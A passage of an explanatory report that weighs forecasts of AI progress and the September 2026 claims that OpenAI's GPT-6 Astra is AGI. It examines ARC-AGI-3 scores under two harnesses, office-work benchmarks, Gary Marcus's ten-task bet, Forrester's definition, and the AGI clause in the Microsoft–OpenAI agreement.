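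Nearly all these misses concern mathematics, programming or test scores, where AI has improved fastest. They are good grounds for expecting AI to pass the next test sooner than a panel predicts, but much weaker evidence about when AI will do a whole job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's workplace data that some forecasts about whole jobs have been too early.

### FutureSearch and the superhuman coder

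The forecasting company FutureSearch argued for caution before most of this evidence existed. Its forecasters contributed estimates to Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 study of when a superhuman coder would arrive. Their median was in the early 2030s, several years later than the date in the scenario. They used the same step-by-step method, so their later date implied that the remaining steps would take longer.

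They were right that the steps were large. Agents have done far worse at maintaining a program over many changes than at fixing isolated bugs, and OpenAI's agents still often fail at research tasks that take a few hours. For a few months, the AI Futures Project's own predicted dates for full coding automation were close to FutureSearch's.

However, agents have since translated Bun, and horizons have grown faster than in 2025. No company has announced a superhuman coder, so FutureSearch's date could still be right. But the scenario needed a superhuman coder mainly because its authors expected fully automated coding to bring the large acceleration in research. If METR's estimate is correct, much of that acceleration has come without one, so a long delay before the superhuman coder would not mean an equally long delay in everything expected to follow it.

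## How have claims that AGI has arrived been judged?

In September 2026, while forecasters were debating dates from 2027 onwards, two of the AI industry's best-known executives said that AGI had already arrived, both referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The independent specialists who responded were mostly sceptical. Between them, they checked whether the claim came with a definition, whether outsiders had tested the system, whether comparisons used the same conditions, and whether the system could do real work.

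### Who claimed what

On 3 September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing about Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He said that in a few years people might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted by the technology writer Siegler.

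Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, which OpenAI trained on Nvidia chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang put the number of chips at 100,000, after deleting a post that said 300,000, and that the AI researcher Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly did, since he also promised 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

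Brockman then shared Huang's post and, according to Business Today (2026), added that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". This claim is harder to test than one about Astra because it isn't tied to a particular model.

OpenAI's president made the claim to reporters, but the company's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not repeat it. The page calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and uses the letters "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

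The AGI Society pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman had come closer to a definition earlier in the year, when he put himself at "70 to 80% there". In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he describes a future AI with uneven abilities that could still do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. An outsider could check Astra against that standard by looking for ordinary computer tasks at which it fails.

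### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

The most striking independent evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games. Players are not told the rules or the goal. They have to explore, work out what each action does, infer what counts as winning and plan how to win.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the foundation compares AI with people. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who finished it. In its stronger setup, Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many moves on average.

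This is better evidence of general ability than a high score on a programming test, because Astra had to learn each game as it played. The result also surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, including one that used a few symbols to record the order in which to lengthen and shorten two moving parts.

However, efficiency can also be measured by cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817. That would have paid for more than a thousand human attempts at a game, including a completion bonus for each, at the rates ARC Prize paid its testers.

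ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A manager who tries the same approach with two employees may get different results, and may also have to decide what the goal should be.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leaves out much else. He doubts that a single test for AGI will ever exist. He was also confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't.

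### Why did Astra score both 62.7% and 99.9%?

ARC Prize published both scores on the day of the launch. The model was the same, but the harness was different.

In the standard harness, only the notes Astra writes carry over from one move to the next. If it works out that a switch turns a bridge but doesn't write that down, it may have to work it out again. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the conversation gets too long.

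ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory made far more difference than effort. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observes, Astra did better with its effort set to "none" in OpenAI's harness than at maximum effort in the standard one. (Oddly, low effort in the standard harness was worse than none.)

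OpenAI had been arguing for its own harness since July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8% under the official conditions. According to The Decoder, the company argues that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that it uses standard settings to keep comparisons between companies fair.

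Both are right, because the two harnesses measure different things. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the 99.9% can reasonably be compared with human results. It also reflects the performance a customer could get from Astra with OpenAI's software. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which Astra could not do.

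Models can be compared fairly only on their standard scores. OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, and disclosed in a footnote that Astra's score came from a different harness. The Next Web admits that it repeated the comparison with Sol without that caveat. Under the same conditions as the other two, Astra scored 62.7%, about twice Opus 5's score and eight times Sol's, so the model itself had improved a great deal.

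Other software can apparently have the same effect on a competitor's model. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, says that Opus 5 reached 99.95% in its harness. This is the vendor's own result and may not be comparable with ARC Prize's. If it holds up, a near-perfect score can't make Astra AGI unless Opus 5 was already AGI with the right software around it.

Some of OpenAI's other figures changed around the launch. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft for journalists had put the ARC-AGI-3 score at 98.6%, and that OpenAI briefly cut Astra's published *hallucination* rate, how often it makes things up, from 4.2% to 2.0% before restoring it. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed the shifting numbers to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small changes to get the best score. The ARC-AGI-3 change may have a simpler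 explanation, since the table shows 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI's stated policy is to report the best score at any setting. Choosing the best of six results raises a model's reported score, but here it added little more than a percentage point.

### Does Astra outperform people at most valuable work?

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the tests of computer use and office tasks are more relevant to it than the games are. Business Standard splits the definition into two requirements, doing a broad range of work and doing it without constant direction, and finds that Astra comes closer to this autonomy than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI's own figures show the size of the improvement.

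| Test | What the AI does | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operates a computer (part marks count) | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic professional tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming and system administration | 57.9% | 37.3% |
| AutomationBench | Business processes with many steps | 41.4% | 18.1% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | Data analysis | 40.9% | 30.5% |

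OpenAI's table has no human scores, so none of these numbers shows that Astra outperforms people. Its 41.4% on AutomationBench would be impressive if skilled office workers completed only 35% of the tasks, but far short of human performance if they completed 95%. Even without human scores, Astra probably hasn't met Brockman's earlier standard of doing almost any intellectual task on a computer, because it failed more than half of the benchmark's business processes.

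The Charter also covers work in general, much of which people do with their hands. Astra could excel at every task in the table and still not outperform people at *most* valuable work, unless the definition excludes jobs such as nursing, cooking and electrical work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the standard itself. She told Information Age that wages, laws and institutions determine which work counts as economically valuable, and asked why that should set the threshold for intelligence.

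Astra looked less impressive in outside tests. Live Science reports that it scored 61 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and behind models from Anthropic and Meta. Astra ranked well below its predecessor on the firm's test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, which is probably the closest of these tests to the Charter. It also did worse at customer support and at reasoning over long documents. On a revised version of the index, which Artificial Analysis published on 7 September, Astra tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A change in the list of tests was enough to move Astra up or down the ranking, so it is hard to see how it could have crossed a threshold that none of its rivals had.

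Evidence from real work since then supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's agents still often need help with research tasks that take a few hours, and even GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote down his criteria well before the launch. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic. They chose ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

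| Whose ability the task requires | Tasks |
|---|---|
| An ordinary adult | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same with a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn a new video game within hours |
| An expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

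The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. Ten separate systems can't share the work. Some tailoring to each task is acceptable, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's time. A panel of judges will decide. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, so nobody can blame a failure on slow progress in robotics.

Before the launch, Marcus wrote in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that he would be surprised if Astra managed even five. He accused enthusiasts of treating success in one kind of mathematics as evidence of success at everything. He argued that mathematics is a special case because developers can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers.

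On launch day, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model a genuine advance and took its symbolic notes as support for an approach he had promoted for years. He also complained that OpenAI had given early access to enthusiasts but not to sceptics. As far as he knew, he said, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. A few days later, after Huang's post, Business Today reported Marcus's view that Astra met only one or two. Marcus said Huang had offered no evidence or definition, and that this felt like a "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

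Learning a new video game is the most likely success, given the ARC-AGI-3 results. Turning proofs into computer code is another candidate, though the bet requires a system to succeed with all 20 papers sampled from different fields. The translation of Bun would not meet the programming criterion, because the agents had an existing program to copy and still introduced bugs. The biographies and legal briefs must contain nothing made up, but Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for Sol. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis strengthens the case for AI on scientific discovery, but a mathematician guided the search.

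Most people would fail at least six of these ten tasks, and an ordinary adult might pass four, so a score of one or two is less damning than it sounds. Passing eight is good evidence that a system is general, but failing to reach eight doesn't show that it falls short of human intelligence. The four tasks for ordinary adults are a better test of that, and the total alone doesn't reveal whether Astra failed those or the harder ones.

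### The best case for the claim

The consultancy Forrester makes this objection to Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, arguing that sceptics keep moving the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. It notes that Marcus helped write the ten-ability definition but then judged Astra by his bet instead.

Forrester's case is stronger than Brockman's and Huang's in one respect, because Forrester wrote its definition in August 2025, a year before Astra. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across many fields by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages. The first, "competent AGI", works within one field under close supervision.

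Forrester considers tool-building achieved because Astra wrote its own software while playing ARC-AGI-3. It thinks Astra barely meets the standard for learning, because what the model learns disappears when a session ends. Collaboration is the weakest part, because Astra can clarify what a user wants but doesn't adapt to someone's preferences over months as a colleague would.

A system that works in only one field and under close supervision lacks the breadth and independence that most people mean by AGI and that Forrester's own general definition requires. On Google DeepMind's scale, "Competent AGI" means matching the median skilled adult on *most* cognitive tasks, which is far more demanding. Forrester also treats two different experiments as one. Astra wrote its game-playing software in a third harness, which let it run code, not in the harness that produced the 62.7% result. Forrester's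 article does show that a sensible person can honestly call Astra AGI, but only by choosing an unusually low threshold.

Johnson reaches the opposite conclusion from the same lack of agreement. She doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But the lack of a stable definition is a reason to reject the question, and it undermines a confident "no" as much as a confident "yes". Her criticism of OpenAI is stronger. She argues that a high score shows only that a system is good at a particular test, and that Brockman went from such scores to claiming a new era without supplying the steps in between.

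### Earlier claims

Similar claims go back to 2023, when *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, described GPT-4 as an early and still incomplete version of AGI. GPT-4's low score on the ten-ability test and its very short time horizon do not support that description. Still, the paper claimed less than its title suggested, and it was right that a single model had become useful across a surprising range of subjects.

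Elon Musk had a different reason to say that AGI had arrived. According to Fletcher and Khan, his lawsuit against OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 and two later versions had already achieved a form of AGI. Daniela Amodei at least compared Claude with a clear human standard, but only in coding.

The writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, rejected this claim at the start of 2026. Chen and colleagues (2026) also argued, in an essay in *Nature*, that AGI was already here. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this argument confused benchmark scores with the ability to cope with new situations, which had been central to the original idea of AGI. Astra has since weakened that reply a little by coping with unfamiliar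 games in ARC-AGI-3, though only in a closed world with fixed rules.

Huang had made the same claim in March 2026, but with a definition and qualifications that he had dropped by September. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang about an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said AGI had arrived, then pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, contrasts the claim with recent research papers that had concluded the opposite.

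### The expert panel

For a time, OpenAI could not have decided by itself whether AGI had arrived. AGI had legal consequences under its agreement with Microsoft, and leaked documents had tied the term to about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that "an independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, according to Willison's history of the clause.

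A lot of money depended on whether AGI had arrived. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist. Fletcher and Khan suggest that such a threshold can also give both companies a reason to delay and to keep the definition vague.

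The companies removed these incentives on 27 April 2026, four months before Astra's launch. Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Directions on Microsoft (2026) concludes that the "until AGI" clause is gone, and Brockman told reporters in September that AGI no longer had any effect under the contract. The panel therefore appears to have nothing left to decide, so OpenAI's executives can say that AGI has arrived without triggering an outside review under the agreement.
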